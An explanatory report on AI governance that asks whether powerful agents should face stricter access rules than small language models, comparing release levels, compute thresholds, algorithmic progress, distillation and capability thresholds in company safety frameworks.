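# Should access to a highly capable AI agent be treated differently from access to a small language model?

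## What separates a small language model from an agentic system, and what does "access" mean?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text that fits what came before. Some are small enough to run on a phone, where they answer questions and do little else. Others form the core of agents, which are systems that browse the web, write and run programs, and work through long tasks while the user does something else. Access to these systems also varies. Anyone may download some of them, while others run only on the developer's computers, sometimes only for vetted customers. Developers and governments have not settled whether powerful agents should come with stricter conditions than small models. The two kinds of system differ in more than one respect, which complicates the comparison.

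### Parameters, training and size

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set the strength of the connections between layers of simple processing units. During pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text. Whenever the model predicts the next fragment badly, an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little toward a better prediction. Post-training then refines the model with more selective examples, and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the resulting file of parameters, however, costs almost nothing.

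A small language model has few enough parameters to run on a laptop or phone, typically up to several billion, though definitions vary. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to be practical for one user. Most models under 10 billion parameters met that definition in 2025. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of fitting a small model into a mobile app, puts the usual limit at 3 billion.

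E2B, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 4 family, is an example of a small language model. Google released the family in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026). E2B has 2 billion "effective" parameters, plus some large tables used only for quick lookups. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4*, says that it runs without an internet connection on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The memory a model needs depends on how precisely each parameter is stored. Google lists 11.4 gigabytes for E2B at the default 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which is called quantization, reduces this to 2.9 gigabytes, and a special mobile format reduces it to 1.1. The family's largest dense model, with 31 billion parameters, needs 69.9 gigabytes at 16 bits and 17.5 at 4.

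Stronger compression keeps moving the boundary between small and large models. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, far too much for a phone. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) describes a version that stores each parameter as plus or minus one, with a shared scaling factor for each group of parameters. This version takes up 3.9 gigabytes and fits on an iPhone 17 Pro. In November Edge0 (2026) released a model with 145 billion parameters that runs on a compatible laptop and uses 29 gigabytes of memory at its peak. Both models are small by the hardware test but not by parameter count.

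A model with few parameters can also be trained on a lot of data. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* presents a 1.2-billion-parameter model that the company pre-trained on 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), up from 10 trillion for its previous version.

Small models often lack reliability. In *Less Is More*, the task was simply to write short hints for a game in a fixed data format. Given the same prompt as a large cloud model, a small one might translate the format's labels into another language, stop partway through, or produce valid formatting with the wrong content. These errors are a nuisance in a chatbot, but they matter more when other software has to act on the output.

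### From model to agent

A model on its own only produces text. To let it take actions, a developer adds a scaffold (also called a "harness"), software that gives the model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a running example that shows what this involves. A user wants help to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The scaffold sends the model this request with a list of tools, say web browsing, code execution and document writing, and the format for calling each one. The model first outputs a plan to find recent studies, get the figures, analyse them and write a summary. It then outputs a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the browser and a search query. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and feeds it all back into the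 model, which then outputs a call to open one of the articles. If the article is behind a paywall, the scaffold returns the error message, and the next output might pick a different source or ask the user a question. Later the model writes a short program to chart a dataset. The program crashes, the scaffold returns the crash report, and the model writes a corrected program. The cycle ends when the model outputs a finished summary instead of another call.

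*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes this cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The model only turns text into text, while the scaffold searches, runs code and stores memory. The same model can therefore be part of quite different systems. In the experiments in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a model produced only plans for selecting training data when it had a weak scaffold, but produced valid selection policies when it had a strong one.

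There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that even the leading companies stress different things, with OpenAI describing systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" and Anthropic describing models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires memory that persists between interactions, plans of several steps, the use of outside tools, and enough freedom to act without approval of each step. At their core, these definitions describe much the same thing, a model joined to software that lets it plan, use tools and take many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one.

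How many steps a system takes, and how consequential they are, depends on its autonomy, which is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving what it does next. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the designer's choice. They hold the model, the tools and the computer fixed and vary only the user's role, through five levels. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on request. At the middle level, the user is a consultant who comments on the agent's plan and vouches for its sources, but the agent does the work. At the highest level, the user only observes, but can use an emergency stop.

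That independence has a limit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, developed for use inside ExxonMobil, that rates what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do, with ability setting the upper limit. A system that can only recognise patterns cannot run a supply chain, whatever anyone permits. Within that limit the organisation is free to choose, and it may well restrict a very capable agent to supervised steps while letting a simpler one work unsupervised on a narrow job.

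### Two differences, four combinations

The small model on a phone and the powerful agent therefore differ in both ability and autonomy. If the agent deserves stricter treatment, the reason could be either difference or the combination. It also helps to look at systems that have much of one and little of the other.

Gemma 4 E2B, used as an offline chatbot, is weak and only answers, but a weak system can also act. The Decoder describes FunctionGemma, a Google model with 270 million parameters that turns conversational commands into phone operations, such as switching on the flashlight, creating a contact or sending an email. It has little autonomy because each action follows a command. Feng and colleagues imagine a clearer case of a weak but autonomous system, an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background of an application with nobody watching.

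The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how strong reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In that setting, they produced solutions to set problems and took no action in the outside world. Strong systems that do act include coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which the same report lists as an example of an AI agent.

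A rule based only on ability would treat the Olympiad models and the coding agent alike, while one based only on autonomy would group the coding agent with the calculator. Neither result is obviously absurd, but both need to be justified.

### What "access" covers

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways developers released systems between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, whereas discussions of access often assume only two options, open and closed.

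| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected outputs | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, with time in between to study harms | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A web page or chat window; the model stays on the developer's servers | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | An interface through which other software can query the model, and sometimes adjust it | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
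| Downloadable | The weights, without some other components such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a timetable, which a developer can use to move a model through several of them. In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and a download later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Solaiman also separates the level of access from the decision to make it public or gated, meaning open only to people the developer has selected. Access therefore includes at least what a person receives and who may receive it.

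The most important break in the table comes between the API and the download. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that a file of weights is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use. A developer who keeps the file on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. It combines controls on use (who may use the system, and for what) with controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the rules on use. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged applications for social media posts case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could see what customers were doing.

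Withholding part of the information is a poor substitute. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Anyone who looked online for a replacement could restore the full chatbot, while everyone else had a model that produced no text. Shevlane concludes that no amount of partial disclosure limits users to good uses.

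After release, hosting leaves the developer with a set of controls that Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, sum up in five verbs:

- monitor: look for signs of abuse in how people use the model
- throttle: limit how much any one user can get out of it
- revoke: cut off a user, or withdraw an ability that has proved harmful
- patch: strengthen the safeguards for everyone at once
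- retire: switch the model off

A developer that publishes weights can do none of this to a copy already downloaded. It can publish a better version, but the old one stays in circulation. People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards cheaply, which is one reason *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

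Hosting a model does not guarantee control over it. Users share passwords, and a competitor can train a new model on its outputs. But the host at least has a chance to notice such misuse and respond.

Much of an agent's autonomy comes from its scaffold, which is separate from the model's weights. A company that hosts a complete agent can make it ask permission before spending money or deleting anything. Someone who downloads the weights also writes the scaffold and decides how often, if ever, the agent asks. API customers may write their own scaffolds too, but their requests still pass through the host's servers.

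In the years Solaiman surveyed, language models with fewer than six billion parameters generally fell toward the open end of the gradient, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, fell toward the closed end. This was common industry practice, but there were exceptions even then, such as OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters. Since then, Google has published the weights of a 31-billion-parameter model, and Edge0 has published those of a 145-billion-parameter model.

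People disagree about what should replace the habit. One answer is to make every system available on the same terms, whatever it can do. Its defenders can argue that if a few firms keep the strongest systems to themselves, those firms also decide who benefits. Solaiman counts this concentration of power among the most prominent reasons for openness. Another answer is to restrict large models and leave small ones free. Size is at least easy to measure, and some laws already use a related measure, the compute threshold, which triggers legal duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A third answer is to tie access to capability and autonomy. This would restrict a small agent with dangerous skills, even if it fitted on a phone, but let a large, harmless model circulate freely. Toh and Jain defend a version of this view in one of several published proposals for tiers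 of access.

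## Does a model's size tell you how dangerous it is?

A rule that restricts large models but not small ones needs a measure of size. Size can be measured by parameter count or by training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The best-known legal thresholds use training compute. Hardly anyone defends it as a direct measure of danger, so the dispute is about whether it is a good enough proxy, and for what purpose.

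### Why regulators count operations

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each training token. Liquid AI's LFM2.5, with 1.2 billion parameters and 28 trillion tokens, would therefore have taken roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Training a model of the same size on the previous version's 10 trillion tokens would have taken about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. A limit on parameters treats these two models the same, although one used nearly three times as much training compute.

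Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the standard case for using training compute as an indicator of risk. They start from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably as training compute increases. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, and a model that can do more can also do more harm. More people will probably rely on it, too, so its failures matter more.

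Their other reasons are practical. Developers plan large runs and can estimate the number of operations in advance, so duties such as guarding the weights against theft can apply during training. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. A developer might also adjust a model to do worse on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable, but using the same methods, it cannot cut compute without making the model worse. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices.

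Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give nearly the same list in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, but Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, so this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both papers also list as an advantage that outsiders can verify compute. A cloud company, for example, could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all currently rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

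Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is an indirect measure of risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. On some tasks models get worse for a while as their loss improves, and on others their ability seems to jump. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve only as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer study. Tests of what those models can do then help decide which safeguards they need. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they carry out a thorough assessment.

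How accurate a compute threshold needs to be depends on what it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) separates rules about process, such as a duty to register a model, from rules that prevent developers from deploying certain models in certain ways. If a crude threshold triggers registration, the worst outcome is that some company does unnecessary paperwork. Preventing deployment requires carefully weighing harms and benefits. A limit on access is much closer to a ban on deployment than to a registration requirement, so compute could be adequate for the laws that now use it and still be a bad basis for deciding who gets access to a model.

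### What the thresholds require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. While the order was in force, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined the same threshold with a computing cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

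States have since filled part of the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 again uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold of operations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states that had enacted statutes on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026.

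All these duties fall on developers, and none of the thresholds limits who may use a model. A developer that crosses a threshold can still sell the model to anybody or publish the weights, provided it meets its obligations. It may decide after an evaluation that some users should not have the model, but the number of operations does not determine that. ARI thinks the American rules are too weak even as rules for developers. It objects in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

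The thresholds were meant for a few exceptional systems, but they now cover far more models than they once did and may soon cover much of the industry. In 2024 no deployed model had passed 10^26 FLOP, so critics could say that threshold had no practical effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest training runs have now probably exceeded it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

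### The same ability for less compute

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds are shortsighted. She points out that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Known harms of scale, such as a greater tendency to memorise private data, show up in models far below either threshold. Her main argument is that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too fast for any fixed threshold to work. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores from models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

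Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presented some of the same comparisons to policymakers, though Cohere, as a developer, has an interest in the outcome. The comparisons use parameter counts, which a compute threshold does not measure. The developers' published token counts, 15 trillion for Llama 3 and 3.5 trillion for Falcon, allow a fairer test. By the rule of six, Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP to train and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Falcon therefore used about five times as much compute, though it has more than twenty times as many parameters. It still performed worse, so Hooker's point holds for compute as well.

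Dean Ball, a policy writer, adds an economic objection in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. American banking law regulates banks by the amount of capital they hold, which works tolerably well because banks generally want to grow. But compute is a cost, so AI companies would try to use less of it even without a law, and a threshold gives them one more reason to. Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are ordinary progress, not evasion, and that a company with fixed methods still gives up ability when it cuts compute. That answers the charge that thresholds are easy to dodge, but not the more serious problem that methods do not stay fixed.

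Better training methods and data let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, which researchers call algorithmic progress. If an ability first requires C operations and that requirement shrinks by a factor of r every year, it reaches a compute threshold of T after log(C/T) / log(r) years. Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold is 10^25. If the compute needed for that skill falls threefold a year, it reaches the threshold after log(10) / log(3), or about 2.1 years.

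For some time, the standard estimate was that training becomes three times as efficient each year. That figure comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, whose data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, the research group where Ho works, Ho's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho cautions that these numbers are rough and might be different on another day. Published estimates for pre-training alone range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, because companies often keep their compute secret and benchmarks become too easy too quickly to show a long trend.

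*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI development. The paper measures how fast later developers can match an ability that somebody has already reached, which is what matters for a threshold. Two ways of averaging the data gave 16-fold and 60-fold a year. After allowing for other evidence, the paper forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

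The choice of rate makes a large difference. The table is for an ability that initially needs 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows when developers could reach it with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about what LFM2.5 took.

| Yearly reduction | Basis | Time to fall below 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the range from Epoch AI | 3.3 years | 9 years |
| 3-fold | Older standard figure | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
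| 10-fold | Best guess from Epoch AI | 1 year | 2.7 years |
| 20-fold | Forecast from MIRI | 9 months | 2.1 years |
| 50-fold | High end of the range from Epoch AI | 7 months | 1.6 years |

The last column is much shakier than the one before it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that 88% of the efficiency gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, came from changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. If most progress is like this, small runs gain less than large ones, and an ability may take far longer to reach a phone than a constant rate suggests. The evidence for this is thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23. They also did not measure the effect of better data, which Ho suspects accounts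 for much of the recent improvement.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in an AI newsletter, defends thresholds. It argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so a new danger will probably show up in them first. If so, a threshold gives the regulator early warning, even if models trained with less compute acquire the same ability a year later. This is more useful to a government that wants warning than to one that wants to stop the ability from spreading, because the later models that spread it will fall below the threshold.

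Training compute no longer always gives regulators an early indication of which models are most capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. A regulator who examined only the model trained with more compute would have examined the weaker one.

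### Moving the line

If the compute requirement falls every year, a regulator could lower the threshold to match. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the figure, and the Act's preamble mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. But if the requirement fell tenfold a year, the European threshold would have to drop to 10^23 FLOP within two years. It would then cover LFM2.5, a model for phones, because other developers had learned to do more with the same number of operations, even though LFM2.5 itself had become no more dangerous.

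There are also reasons to raise a threshold. Computing gets cheaper, so smaller companies cross any fixed threshold, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless. Heim and Koessler accept both reasons. Ball thinks a threshold fails whether it rises or stays fixed. If it rises with the frontier, it covers only the largest companies, which he believes already take safety seriously, while smaller ones soon match the same abilities below it. A fixed threshold eventually brings much of the industry under government oversight.

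One proposed fix is to index the threshold to a year, as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could refer to 10^25 FLOP of "2023-level effective compute", so that an efficient new model would count as using more compute than it actually did. This would handle LFM2.5 correctly. But Pistillo and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. Someone would have to choose a performance measure and an efficiency rate, and the rates in the table differ enough to produce very different laws.

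Hooker prefers a threshold that moves automatically with the distribution of models released each year, together with an index of several performance measures. A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. But it would cover the top few percent even in a year when all models were harmless, and it would miss most of the dangerous models if many were released in the same year.

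AI companies have recently shown interest in measuring risk by pre-training loss, which would remove the first weak step in inferring risk from compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Under the proposal, laboratories would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. For example, pre-training loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

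Pre-training progress seems to have sped up at OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on a fixed test set had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Their chart plots loss against release dates, not compute, so it cannot separate larger runs from better methods. Caputo (2025) had instead seen growing evidence that progress through larger pre-training runs was ending, which would have removed much of the basis for compute rules. Pre-training still matters a great deal, but an operation count calibrated on the models of 2023 may be a poor guide to those of 2026.

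### Small students of large models

Distillation is a direct way to reach an ability with less compute. A developer has a large "teacher" model produce outputs, then trains a smaller "student" on them. The student needs far less training because it does not have to extract the same patterns from raw text. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If that ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10^24 and fall below both the European and the American compute thresholds. The ratio may well not hold, because DistilBERT and its teacher were tiny by present standards and did much simpler tasks than an agent does.

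*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, describes distillation as a possible way around the AI Act, but one that probably wouldn't work. The 10^25 compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model is high-impact. Article 51 also lets regulators classify a model as high-impact based on benchmarks and other indicators, whatever its compute. A distilled model could therefore come under the heavier duties, but only after someone noticed what it could do. By then the developer might have published it, and regulators would have lost the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that they can apply it before training.

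Counting the operations differently would help a little. The Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, such as the teacher's outputs, in the total, but it does not mention training the teacher, which took most of the computation. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They reason that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that developers would otherwise have to recalculate the total for every altered version. This simplification was sensible in 2024, but post-training has since become a major source of ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's lower training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model.

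### Computation after training

A developer or user can also make a model more capable by using more computation when it runs, called inference compute, without changing its weights. For example, a reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and software can request many answers and keep the best. A threshold based on training compute does not count inference compute.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training, such as better prompting and tools, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, might with these improvements perform like one trained with between 4 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The upper figure is above the American threshold too. Hooker considers such improvements one of the main reasons training compute is a poor guide to risk.

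Adding inference compute to the legal total would be difficult because, as *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains, the total would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The same file could be below the threshold on one person's laptop and above it in another person's data centre. However, extra inference compute helps only until the model reaches a plateau, and getting past the plateau takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to make good use of most of it. The paper tentatively suggests adding a second, lower threshold for pre-training alongside the 10^26 one, which would at least cover more of the models that extra inference could make dangerous.

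Falling prices make this route more practical. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. At those prices, an attacker who could afford a thousand attempts at a problem with the older model could afford several hundred thousand with the newer one.

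The 13-fold figure describes prices for running a model, so it does not belong in the table of training compute. Part of the decline comes from cheaper hardware and competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and estimated that better algorithms contributed only about threefold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices from across the market and found that they fell only about twofold a year after adjustment for quality. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to offset the lower price per token.

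The two results are compatible, since Zhu tracks what the market charges, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to do a fixed task. The cheapest way matters more for misuse, because a person who wants one particular dangerous ability doesn't need the newest model and can shop around for the lowest price.

Training compute also leaves out an agent's scaffold. Hooker observes that there is no rule for how to count a system in which several models work together, or one whose performance depends on its tools. Retrieval software, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, can supply recent technical knowledge with little or no extra training compute. If a company offers one set of weights both as a chatbot and as an agent that runs programs overnight, the two products have the same training compute, so a rule that restricts large models would treat them the same way.

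Heim and Koessler would leave these differences to later steps. They think developers should test a model with the improvements that people are likely to add, and that separate rules should cover particular applications. This makes sense for a hosted agent, because the company knows which scaffold it supplies. It works less well for published weights, because the developer has to guess what other people will build. Others can also train a published model further, so Pistillo and colleagues accept that open models may warrant a lower threshold for some duties.

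### Small models with dangerous skills

A small specialised model may be dangerous without ever catching up with large general ones. Biological design tools learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of general text, and can help scientists design new molecules. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tools could be used to discover drugs or misused to create pathogens worse than any yet seen. These tools also need little computation. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, changed parts of biochemistry after a few weeks of training on 16 specialised chips.

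The 2023 American order tried to account for this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. This is a good test of the approach, because the drafters had a specific danger in mind and still had trouble. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded the threshold by a factor of six, and many others came within a factor of ten. Hooker notes that these models did not seem clearly more dangerous than earlier ones, so the threshold may have been too low.

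The line also missed models it was presumably meant to catch. A developer could keep biological data below half of the training set, and the model would then fall under the general threshold of 10^26, which was a thousand times higher. Galactica-120B, for instance, can work with biological sequences although they did not make up most of its training data. According to research that Pistillo and colleagues cite, a developer could train a model on all known protein sequences and still avoid scrutiny in this way.

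The number of operations used in training is a poor guide to how dangerous a specialised model is, because what the model can do depends so heavily on the data it learned from. Heim and Koessler concede this and would leave such models to other regulation. A small model may need restrictions because of one specialised skill, while a model with far more training may need none. None of this shows that existing small biological models are dangerous.

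Small general-purpose models mostly follow the large ones, which helps regulators, but the delay is short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several performance measures. A government that exempted every model able to run on a personal computer would therefore exempt models roughly as capable as last year's frontier. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, control through compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett, who works at MIRI, would rather have governments keep the ability to prohibit large training runs now, and to restrict research that makes training more efficient. That is a far more drastic use of a compute threshold than any law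 has adopted, and it depends on stopping progress that competing companies have strong reasons to pursue.

### Regulating the developer instead

Ball eventually proposed, with Ketan Ramakrishnan, that statutes on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House science office, and it did not represent government policy.

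The idea avoids several of the problems above. A company cannot escape its obligations by training its next model more efficiently, because they do not depend on that model's compute. GPT-5 would have been covered whether or not it took less compute than GPT-4.5. Distilled models and models that gained their abilities through post-training would also be covered, as long as a large developer made them. The idea also removes the perverse incentive that Ball saw in compute thresholds, since firms rarely try to become smaller. California's law already takes this approach in part, by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold.

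A rule aimed at large developers does less about small ones. It would not cover a university group that publishes a biological design tool or a start-up that distils a leading model. This omission may be reasonable for frontier AI, which Ball and Ramakrishnan write about, since few organisations can afford to build the most capable general models. The omission matters more for a rule about access, because somebody who downloads a dangerous model can do the same harm with it whatever the size of its developer.

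A rule about developers also doesn't distinguish between one company's products. It would cover Google and all its models, from Gemma 4 E2B on a phone to the strongest model on its servers. Google would have to examine its systems and report on them, but which ones should be restricted would depend on the test results.

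## How is a capability threshold set and measured?

People can misuse a model only if it helps them do something they could not easily do without it. If so, access should depend on what a model can do, and its size or training compute matters only as a sign of its abilities. Compute can still serve as a first filter before training, but once the model exists, the developer can test it. Gemma 4 E2B is small enough to fit on a phone, but the reason it would be free to download is that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.

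A capability threshold is a level of demonstrated ability above which a developer adds stronger safeguards or limits access. The leading AI companies list their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are policies that also describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. These policies are separate from the compute rules in law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, states that the company's main safety policy does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

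### Why companies don't measure risk directly

Ability is a closer proxy for risk than compute, but it is still a proxy. A model that finds software flaws may do little harm if few people want to misuse it, or if software makers fix the flaws quickly. A risk threshold would limit the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A similar rule for AI might require that a model not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain cost by more than a certain number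 of percentage points.

A limit on estimated risk would make a company state in advance how much danger it accepts, so it could not decide after the tests that the result was tolerable. But somebody has to estimate the risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, notes that aviation regulators had data and knew how aircraft fail. AI has little such history and may fail in new ways. Koessler and colleagues add that such a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

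Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company uses a risk threshold to choose its capability thresholds, then relies mainly on the capability thresholds. For instance, the company might accept at most a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. It would then work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk, because doing so involves weighing harms to the public against benefits.

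Companies have followed only half of this advice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, but their frameworks use terms such as "acceptable" or "sufficiently minimized" risk, or harm not becoming "significantly more likely", without giving a probability. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a threshold is in the right place, even if the company measures capability perfectly.

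### From a feared harm to a test

A developer starts setting a threshold by choosing a particular harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to such harm, the company can measure it, and the harm would be immediate or irreversible. People must also have been unable to cause the harm in the same way with the tools of 2021. Political persuasion did not meet these criteria, so OpenAI moved it to other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, kept a threshold for harmful manipulation but labels it exploratory.

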